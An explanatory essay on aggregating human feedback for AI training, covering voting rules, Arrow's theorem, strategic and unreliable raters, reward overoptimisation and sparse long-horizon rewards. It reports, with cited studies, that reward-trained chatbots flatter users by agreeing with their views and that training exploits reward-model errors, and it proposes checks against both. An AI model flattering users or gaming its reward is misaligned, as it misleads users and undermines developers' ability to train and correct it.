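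The winner also depends on which other options are on the list, which is a less welcome property. Suppose we add B′ to the earlier example, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below B. A still wins 51% of its comparisons with each of them. B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of those with B′, an average of 74.5%. B therefore takes the lead, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. In this case, adding B′ helps the option with the higher average value, but adding a clumsy copy of A would have helped A just as arbitrarily.

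This is a practical worry because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though someone must define how close two answers have to be to count as copies. They also report a proof that reward models can do worse than the Borda count. Real models can't score every answer independently, and if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer above another even when every rater preferred the second.

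### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majorities can also contradict themselves. Suppose three people rank three options, best first:

- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Chloe: C, A, B

A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, if Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the majority's preferences. Each option wins half its comparisons on average, so a reward model scores all three equally and predicts a tie for every pair, even though each majority is 2 to 1. Reinforcement learning on those scores then favors none of the options, and which one people get depends on the starting model's existing tendencies.

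In larger groups, reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules lead to three different winners.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better rule can't fully remove the difficulty of combining people's rankings. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent group ranking. He also required that the group prefer A to B if everyone does, and that the group's order of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two. The only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences.

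The theorem means that a designer who builds a reward signal from rankings has to give up at least one of the demands. Borda doesn't meet the last one, which is why the clumsy copy of B could change the result. The theorem doesn't show that combining values is impossible or that all methods are equally bad. With only two options, majority voting meets all the demands. The theorem is also limited to rankings. If everyone's values were on a common scale, ordering options by their average would satisfy the corresponding demands without a dictator, but this brings back the problem of finding that scale.

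A designer can use a maximal lottery instead of a group ranking. The lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would beat it by majority on average. In the cycle above, it picks each option a third of the time, so the results reflect disagreement that a score would hide.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to openly choose a rule for combining judgments, with the help of social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences. They don't recommend one rule for every purpose. In one of their designs, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule merges the rankings before any reward model is trained. In another, a model learns to predict each rater's scores from that rater's characteristics. The designer then simulates the scores of a representative population and combines them. This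 corrects for an unrepresentative pool of raters to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

### How much average value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method falls short by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value the method delivers. They call the largest such ratio over all populations the method's distortion. In the 51-to-49 example, always choosing A gives a ratio of about 2.4.

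The model puts everyone's values between 0 and 1 and has people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in value multiplied by β. A larger β means more consistent raters. At a β of 10, someone who values two options 0.1 apart picks the better one 73% of the time. If each rater contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2, so at a β of 10 every method has some populations for which it delivers at most about a fifth of the best possible average value. Distortion grows with consistency because, as in the example, perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about how much people care.

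Standard preference training does worse than this minimum. When nothing holds the system near its starting model, the distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most of the order of β². Usually, though, training must keep the system near its starting model. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and no function of β limits it if the two options in a pair aren't chosen independently. Nash learning instead trains a policy to be preferred at least half the time in comparisons with any other policy, which is the idea behind maximal lotteries. It guarantees a distortion of about β/2 with or without this constraint, which is the best guarantee possible. In the 51-to-49 example it would still choose A, because A wins the only comparison.

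These are worst cases, and results for real populations may be better. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from their choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 raters, both pooled training and maximising average value left some people worse off than randomly picked answers would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered the average, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

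More informative questions would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, a designer can learn the mix of preferences in a population from two comparisons per rater, as long as each rater's comparisons are kept together. The designer can then pursue any welfare goal, including one that favours the worst off.

Designers can look for hidden disagreement in data they already have. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Raters had judged half the comparisons in the training data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answer's text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two combined, although the model received no information about the two instructions.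 On prompts designed to trick chatbots, a standard model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the method, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so 13% of the time and was nearly as accurate at judging helpfulness.

### Raters who pull the result their way

Conitzer and colleagues show why raters might not be honest. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. If the designer averages the scores, an honest 3 produces a 5, while a 0 produces a 4, which is closer to what the rater wants. If the designer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by lying.

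Borda also gives people reasons to misreport their preferences. Under a strategy-proof rule, nobody can get a better result by misreporting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that, with three or more possible winners, no deterministic voting rule except dictatorship is strategy-proof for all preferences. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) similarly proves that, with two voters and five options, no rule that produces a whole ranking can be strategy-proof while treating the voters alike and respecting unanimous preferences.

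None of this shows how many raters misreport. A contractor paid per label has little to gain from misreporting, but the incentive grows with the stakes. Governments, companies and movements would have a strong reason to influence a signal used to specify humanity's values to a powerful system. Where people take part online, the designer also has to make sure nobody gains by registering several times.

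Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic rater can make the policy from one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with k raters, any fully strategy-proof method can end up with no more than 1/k of the best average welfare, which is 1% for 100 raters. The proof uses a version of the voting theorem to show that such a method must in effect either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Either can be terrible for almost everyone.

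Restricting the problem makes a better result possible. One method estimates each rater's reward separately as a weighted sum of known features, then takes the median weight for each feature. It chooses the policy that does best under cautious estimates. If policies can vary the features independently and each rater's data covers the possible policies well, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater.

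Using the median to resist exaggeration reduces accuracy. One part of the guaranteed bound on lost welfare grows like k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. Keeping that part constant while doubling the number of raters takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The guarantee also relies on the median settling near the average. In the 51-to-49 example it doesn't, because the median person prefers A by 0.1, while on average people prefer B by 0.44. The median resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when they report it honestly.

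Wojtowicz and colleagues study simpler strategy-proof rules, such as letting a randomly chosen rater decide each question. The worst-case loss is again unlimited, but in their four datasets this rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. They also show that pooled training approaches such a rule if raters are perfectly consistent and the system gives answers at the rates it has learned. In the example, the system would then choose A 51% of the time, for an average value of about 0.52. A system trained to give only the top-scoring answer follows the Borda count instead, so raters again have reasons to misreport.

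Payment is another approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists payment schemes that make honest reporting worthwhile even when nobody can check the reports immediately. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Some designers instead give raters more influence as they prove accurate. This suits factual questions, but questions of value may have no standard of accuracy except what other raters think.

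### When a small share of raters is dishonest

A few dishonest raters can change the result of a close comparison. If 5% of the people comparing A and B always choose B, whatever they think, A loses when its support among the honest raters is below 52.6%. Random mistakes by the same 5% would average out.

When honest raters nearly all agree, a small share of opposing votes doesn't change which answer gets the higher reward, but it does shrink the gap. If every honest rater chooses A but 5% of all votes go against it, the reward gap levels off at about 2.9 instead of continuing to grow. That could matter for rare, serious choices on which nearly everyone agrees. The higher reward also stays with the same answer only if the opposing share is small on that particular question, and a group that makes up 1% of all raters can be a large part of those who answer questions few others see.

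Counting choices at least limits each person's influence. Methods that add up estimates of how strongly each rater feels let raters gain more influence by exaggerating, which explains how a single rater can do so much damage in Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof.

They contrast their work with robust estimation, which doesn't model motives and is designed to keep estimates close to the truth even if up to a certain share of the data is corrupt in the worst possible way. This is valuable when raters share one truth. But when they differ in values, a method whose result barely changes whatever 20% of raters do will also barely respond to an honest 20%. In the grant example, the poorer students could be that 20%. A designer can't tell from the labels alone whether a dissenting minority is lying, so excluding it requires other evidence, such as duplicate accounts.

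### Separate models, assemblies and acceptable rules

One reply to these problems is that developers should not combine everyone's judgments into a single signal. They can instead train a reward model for each group, or personalise one by using a handful of a user's choices to estimate where that user lies on a few shared dimensions of taste. If the majority in the example gets A and the minority gets B, the average value is about 0.80, which is higher than if everyone got the same option. This approach seems plainly right for a chatbot's tone or level of detail, although Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

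But separate models help only where people can have separate outcomes. Two groups of friends can go to different restaurants, as Conitzer and colleagues put it, but a national government may need one system for all its citizens. A kidney can go to only one patient. Separate systems with different goals may also come into conflict, which would be more dangerous than the original disagreement between people.

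Citizens' assemblies replace whoever signed up for labelling work with a representative group, and give its members time to hear one another. In the grant example, well-off students might change their vote once they learned how much the information was worth to others, which no formula can work out from a single comparison. An assembly still needs a voting rule to settle remaining disagreements. It could hardly judge the huge number of cases that training requires, so it is better suited to writing principles for others to apply.

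That fits a more basic objection, that the aim should be rules people can accept rather than a sum of everyone's values. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop a view along these lines in a 2025 paper that describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. People who rank every outcome differently may still agree that an assistant should mention financial aid to all applicants, because the rule barely inconveniences most of them and they can see why others need it. Such agreement doesn't require anyone to measure how much a poor student's gain outweighs a rich student's boredom.

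Designers who use rules still face the earlier decisions. Halpern and colleagues note that a written set of principles is itself a product of aggregation, and that someone has to use discretion when principles conflict. The welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested are one way to put such a rule into training. In the example, a floor of 0.4 rules out always choosing A, which gives 49 people nothing, and permits B, which gives everyone at least 0.5. People need to agree on less to set a floor than to set a full common scale, since they only have to settle what counts as too little. But if every policy that one group could accept leaves the other below the floor, no policy satisfies the rule, and the designer still has to weigh one group's loss against the other's.

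## Finding and correcting errors in the feedback

A voting rule combines whatever answers people give, including mistaken ones. Some mistakes fade as a designer collects more answers, while others become entrenched.

Suppose a question has a right answer, in the sense that nearly all raters would settle on it if they had the facts and enough time. Five people answer independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

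10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

When raters make random errors but each is right well over half the time, the majority does better than any single rater. If the question contains a trap, such as a false answer written with great assurance, each rater might be right only 30% of the time. The majority of five independent raters would then be right only about 16% of the time, worse than any single rater, because the error is systematic. With 101 raters, the majority would almost always be right on the ordinary question and almost always wrong on the trap.

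Taking the majority answer from several raters can raise overall accuracy while lowering it on questions that most raters get wrong. If independent raters are each right 70% of the time on nine in ten two-choice questions and 30% of the time on the rest, moving from one rater per question to five raises overall accuracy from 66% to 77%, but lowers accuracy on the questions they usually get wrong from 30% to 16%. Agreement rates don't help identify these questions, because two raters agree 58% of the time on both kinds.

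### How often raters agree

Developers often don't report how often their raters agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, cite a review that found no agreement figures in the methods sections of most major papers on training from human feedback. The usual benchmark for two people comparing the same pair of answers seems to be 60% to 75% agreement, while guessing would produce 50%. *TaP* (2025), which presents a way to generate preference data, compares that range with the nearly 80% agreement among its own human raters. If mistakes are independent, we would expect 60% to 75% agreement from raters who are right 72% to 85% of the time, but also from raters who are wrong that often.

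People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

The sample is small, but the result fits a much older finding from survey research. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people may have no opinion to report, and answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering a survey, but they worry that raters are more likely to make up a preference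 on the spot when the question is about values.

Even experts' scores can be unreliable. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, rating every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scoring guide and practising on examples. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the replies. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

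Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this factor, including nearly all those that a colleague rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply deserved a high score only if it expressly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different standards, not making mistakes.

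Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall coefficient from 0.269 to 0.525. By the standard formula, ten such raters would reach about 0.79, which counts as excellent. But that would only mean that another ten psychiatrists with the same mix of outlooks would produce similar averages, even if the average was nobody's considered view. The low coefficients partly reflect some raters being consistently stricter than others, and asking raters to compare replies instead of scoring them would cancel that out. A more troubling result is that the psychiatrists differed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where mistakes can be fatal, and least on those about attention deficit disorder.

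### Biases that raters share

Longer answers tend to look more helpful, and people may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, lists both among the common errors in preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that wording also affects people's choices, which differ when they read of a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

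Raters' preference for answers that agree with their own views can persist even when feedback is averaged across people who disagree. If half the raters lean left and half lean right, their political preferences might cancel. But a chatbot can often tell from the conversation what its user believes, and if it agrees with each user in turn, raters on both sides reward it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found this kind of flattery, as well as longer answers, in systems trained on learned rewards.

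Fatigue can add noise, when tired raters click at random, or bias, when they stop reading and choose the longer answer. Raters' standards can also drift over weeks, so that a label from March means something different from one in June. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for changes in a rater's condition during the work, but it treats the distortion as a possibility, and it is hard to say how large the distortion is in practice.

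More labels from the same people won't remove these biases, and even when there is no bias at all, extra comparisons bring diminishing gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study an idealised case in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve. They prove that training on M comparisons can't raise the average true reward by more than

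σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, log is the natural logarithm, and p is the share of all answers that suit a prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so at best they help the system find the best suitable answer among those. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 4.5. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the measured gains closely matched growth with the square root of the logarithm.

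### Telling a mistake from a preference

A designer has to recognize a systematic error as an error before correcting it. Suppose a man sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. He may like doughnuts more than he admits, or he may want to eat well and have given in to temptation. An assistant should bring him doughnuts in the first case and perhaps steer him past the shop in the second.

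Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, show how deep this problem goes. They explain behaviour by two unknowns, a reward function that represents what the person wants and a planner that turns wants into actions, with all the person's biases included:

planner(reward) = behaviour

Any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. In a less trivial example, a person who chooses perfectly according to some reward would behave the same way as a person who wants exactly the opposite and always picks the worst option for getting it.

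Watching for longer doesn't help, since the theorem holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because reversing the sign of a reward function hardly makes it more complex, and absurd explanations are often simpler than sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove, with an argument similar to one about corrupt rewards, that for any policy a system might adopt, there is some reward that fits the behaviour and under which the policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward. This is because a policy can't do well both for a reward and for its exact opposite.

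The result applies to ratings as well as to choices about doughnuts, because pressing a button to give a rating is also behaviour. Even the statement "I regret that" is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people's regrets are a better guide to their values than their choices were.

To tell a person's values from their reasoning errors, a designer has to add assumptions about the values or the reasoning that can't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that people more often choose what they value more. Another such assumption is that people reason in one of a few specified ways. In a study of restaurant choices, Owain Evans and colleagues allowed six kinds of planner, including people who fail to foresee their own temptations, and inferred preferences fairly well. But some ambiguity remained, and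 in one case the data fitted either a person who didn't foresee temptation or one whose choices were very noisy.

I think a designer can rule out the perfectly perverse person without controversy. The difficult assumptions are the ones that reasonable people dispute. For example, someone who strongly prefers a benefit now to a larger one later may be making a mistake, or may care less about the future.

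### Giving suspect judgments less weight

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use the Bradley-Terry formula with a factor β for how consistently people choose, as Gölz and colleagues do. Ordinary training uses the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead have an AI judge estimate how likely it is that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and they lower β for suspect choices so that these have little effect on the reward model.

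One such bias appears when people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most think she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Under this method, a statistician who answers correctly keeps full weight, because the judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question.

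In the main experiment, the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. A language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on these labels, about 1.8% after ordinary training, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted weights.

This is a large effect, but Horter and colleagues simulated the labels instead of collecting them from biased people. The method also relies on the judge recognising the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. They also used 20 examples with known answers for each bias to correct the judge where it had the direction backwards. Disputed questions of value have no such known answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and limit their method to errors that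 psychologists have long documented, which seems sensible.

### How training makes errors larger

In that experiment, a quarter of the labels were right, but ordinary training produced a system that was right less than 2% of the time. Consistent with Goodhart's law, training pushes the system towards whatever scores best instead of reproducing the mix of judgments in the data.

Even random errors in a reward model can become harmful when answers are selected by score, because selection favours overrated answers as well as good ones. Suppose a thousand answers are equally good, and the model's errors on them follow a bell curve centred on zero. The errors cancel across the whole set, but the answer with the highest score will typically be overrated by about three standard deviations.

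Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple model of the systematic case:

learned reward = α × acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

Acceptability is the probability that an answer really is acceptable. The spurious feature is something raters reward that has no such merit, such as length, and α measures how well the reward is aligned. In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and the system can give three answers:

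| Answer | Share before training | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the worst but has the highest learned reward. Before training, this hardly matters because the system rarely gives that answer. Across the system's answers, learned reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, and a designer who checked only this correlation would probably be satisfied with the reward model.

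Training changes the shares by the same rule as in the 51-to-49 example, with t equal to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gans gives the average acceptability before training and in the limit of no penalty. Applying the rule in between gives:

| Penalty λ | Share of third answer | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
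| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Training helps at first because the system gives the first answer more often and the second less often. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the system can gain more reward only by moving from the first answer to the third. Acceptability then falls from 0.86 to 0.40 while the learned reward keeps rising very slightly. When λ is below about 0.008, the system is worse than it was before training.

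Leo Gao and colleagues had found a similar curve in experiments in 2023. As Aouad and colleagues describe, the researchers replaced human raters with a fixed reward model, so they could look up the "true" reward of any answer. They trained other reward models on its judgments, then optimised a system against those models. They measured the system's distance from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. The true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of this distance, then levelled off or fell, and the gap between the predicted and true rewards widened. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 with methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

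Aouad and colleagues add a rule for deciding when to stop. In their model, the permitted distance should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Stopping earlier gives up possible gains, and going further risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Their experiments also used a large model in place of people. This makes the true reward measurable, but it removes any error that human raters share. With real raters, the system could fall short of what people want even while the curve showed no problem.

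Another defence is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. Hahami and colleagues derive a simple version of this for estimates that follow a bell curve:

adjusted reward = average estimate − variance / (2λ)

When the penalty λ is weaker, disagreement between the models counts more heavily against an answer, which makes sense because the system is then freer to exploit a mistake. This helps with errors that differ between the models, such as those caused by too few comparisons. But if every model learned from raters who liked the spurious feature, they will all overrate Gans's third answer, and the variance will be too small to matter. Hahami and colleagues note that earlier researchers found such shared failures.

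### Experts, written criteria and help from AI

Expert raters should help most with errors caused by ignorance. A doctor is more likely than a layperson to notice that a fluent medical answer is false. But experts also have systematic biases. Horter and colleagues give the example of physicians who hold on to an initial diagnosis of asthma and discount later signs of heart failure. The psychiatrists' scores also suggest that expertise won't settle what a good answer is when members of the profession disagree about it.

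Written criteria address a different problem, which is that raters may interpret the same question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could answer consistently for years without the designer noticing. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave raters an explicit criterion for each comparison and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, far higher than any agreement the psychiatrists reached. However, its raters were a small group of PhD students, and the project removed 38% of its samples, including 15% on which the raters couldn't agree. That is reasonable when building a test, but a signal for human values can't leave out the hard cases. Written criteria also don't guarantee agreement, since the psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide too. They mainly remove misunderstandings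 about the question, and they pass on any mistake made by whoever wrote them.

AI systems can also criticise an answer before a person judges it, for example by pointing out a false claim buried in a long text. In principle this addresses the biases towards length and confidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports on a related arrangement, in which people guided AI labelling and the AI drew on relevant examples of human judgments. This produced higher agreement than either people or AI alone, but it doesn't show that people judge better after reading an AI's critique. People can make poor use of good advice. In a 2023 study that Gans recounts, radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI and often overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. The researchers recommended giving many cases to either the doctors or the AI alone. Raters who trusted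 the AI too much, however, would miss whatever its critiques left out.

Developers can also have AI models give the ratings, following principles or instructions people have written. These raters don't tire and are very consistent. In *TaP*, AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and agreement between people and AI raters was around 80%, reaching 90% in the best case. But the majority calculation at the start of this section assumed independent errors. AI models that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes, so a majority vote of five may be little more accurate than a single model's rating. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that language models pick up human cognitive biases in training.

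AI raters can also disagree with other automatic judges. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, often conflicted with those of a specialised reward model. These conflicts don't by themselves show which rating was wrong, but designers can have people check those cases. Using AI raters is a good way to reduce errors from fatigue and careless clicking, but it does little to correct errors in the principles or blind spots that the models share.

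### Signs that the signal is wrong

The most useful check during training is to keep collecting careful ratings of the system's current answers and plot them beside the learned reward. If both rise, the reward model probably still matches what these raters want. If the learned reward rises while the new ratings stall or fall, the system is exploiting an error, and the designer should return to an earlier version or collect comparisons on the new kinds of answer. The designer should also check more of the answers with the highest learned rewards, because a random sample can miss them. In Gans's example, a random sample of 50 answers before training would contain the third answer once on average, and might easily not contain it at all.

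Fresh ratings only help if they are better than the old ones. Raters who spend longer on each answer, look up its claims and don't know its learned reward score will catch many confident falsehoods. But if they also prefer long answers, their ratings will rise with the learned reward as answers get longer. A designer can test for this by comparing two versions of an answer that differ only in length, or only in how sure they sound. To test for flattery, the designer can have users with opposite opinions ask the system the same question and see whether the substance of its answer changes.

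Asking raters the same question more than once reveals unstable judgments, especially if the designer changes the wording or swaps the order of the answers. Including a few questions with known answers in each batch shows whether raters' standards have drifted. If even careful raters share a mistaken belief about consequences, these checks won't expose it, and the error may show up only when the consequences occur.

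## Giving a signal for goals that lie years ahead

Many of the things people care about most take years to turn out well or badly. A rater can judge a school reform after a month and risk being wrong, or wait ten years and judge it by its results. Waiting makes each judgment more accurate but leaves the system with very few judgments to learn from.

### How little a late verdict conveys

A yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit of information. If a project succeeds with probability p, the average is

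−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A success-or-failure verdict provides an average of 1 bit of information when the project had a 50% chance of success, about 0.47 bits when it had a 90% chance and about 0.08 bits when it had a 99% chance, because an expected verdict adds little information. If raters judge 100 ten-year projects only once each, when the projects end, they supply at most 100 bits in a decade, and only about 8 bits if each project had a 99% chance of success.

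That is too little even to compare two policies reliably. Suppose a designer splits the projects evenly between a policy that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. After ten years, there is nearly a one in five chance that the worse policy will have done at least as well as the better one.

A verdict on a whole project also doesn't show which of its thousands of actions contributed to its success or failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A simple learner makes every action in a successful project more likely, including the mistakes, and every action in a failed one less likely. Over many projects, the mistakes appear more often in the failures, so the learner eventually makes them less likely. But if one decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, and half the projects include it, it takes about 40,000 projects for the effect to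 be twice its standard error.

Discounting can remove the distant result altogether. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the multiplier for a reward ten years off is

0.99³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶

so the system would take a reward of 1 today over a thousand trillion in ten years. To keep half the weight after ten years, the designer would have to raise the daily factor to about 0.99981. Small rewards that the system can repeat then become very attractive. A loop that earns 0.01 a day forever has a return of about 53, slightly more than a reward of 100 at the end of the decade. If the task has a fixed end, the designer can avoid both problems by not discounting, but that does nothing for credit assignment.

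### Whether systems can learn from so little

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models get from two kinds of training. A language model that learns to predict text gets a correction for every token (a word or part of one). Ord estimates that each correction provides at most 16 bits early in training and perhaps 3 later. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether it was right gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimates that learning only from the final result provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training.

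Both figures are upper limits, as Ord says himself, and a model may learn less. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether you completed a task is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's hasty comment online. Graded scores could convey more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. He guesses that reinforcement learning will keep producing great skill at the tasks developers train on, with less of the breadth that text prediction gave.

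*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the method nevertheless works strikingly well on language models, sometimes with strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It attributes this to the fact that the few bits in the reward all bear on the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. Training a model to copy its own successful attempts provides far more bits but works less well. According to the essay, though, a few bits can change a model only a little, so the model must already succeed fairly often before this training starts.

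A related dispute concerns cost. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when running the model. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that such estimates rest on little data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

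Experiments on long tasks mostly support the optimists. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and so on while respecting a budget and personal preferences. One reward gave partial credit for each requirement the plan met. Another gave 1 for a plan that met them all and 0 for anything else. The models then planned 1,000 new trips, with these shares of fully correct plans:

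| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 60.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that all-or-nothing reward is insufficient, since some other reward did better at every size. That seems too harsh, because the best alternative was ahead by at most 3.3 points, while all-or-nothing reward added 27 to 41 points. Both rewards in the table arrive once, at the end of an attempt, so the table compares graded with ungraded verdicts and doesn't test feedback along the way. Sparse reward did cause trouble when success was rare. A model trained only on the hardest trips got 25.9% of the test plans right, compared with 49.9% for one trained on a mixture.

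In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a much longer task, reproducing the results of research papers, which can take more than 12 hours. They split its attempts into overlapping pieces and increased the time limit in stages. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 55.9 to 62.6 out of 100. Another model graded each attempt against a detailed list of criteria, so the agent got more than one bit of information per attempt.

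Systems can therefore learn from sparse reward, but they do so by making a very large number of attempts. Wu and colleagues' training involved about 40,000, with eight attempts at each of 1,000 trips in each of five passes. At a rate of 100 ten-year projects per decade, 40,000 attempts would take 4,000 years.

### Whether people can tell a good result

People often confuse that claim with the claim that raters can't tell whether a long-term result is good. Better learning doesn't help with this second problem, because if the verdicts are wrong, a system that needs fewer of them will reach the wrong behaviour sooner. The reply to Ord sets the issue aside in a footnote by assuming a perfectly specified reward. That assumption is nearly true for trip planning, because a program can check whether a plan stays within budget.

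Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that chatbots learn to please users in the moment rather than serve their long-term well-being, while a good mentor or therapist is willing to displease them. They cite one study in which people readily took personal advice from AI systems but were no better off for it, and another in which flattering models made users more dependent and less inclined to act well towards others. They want developers to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being, using measures such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals.

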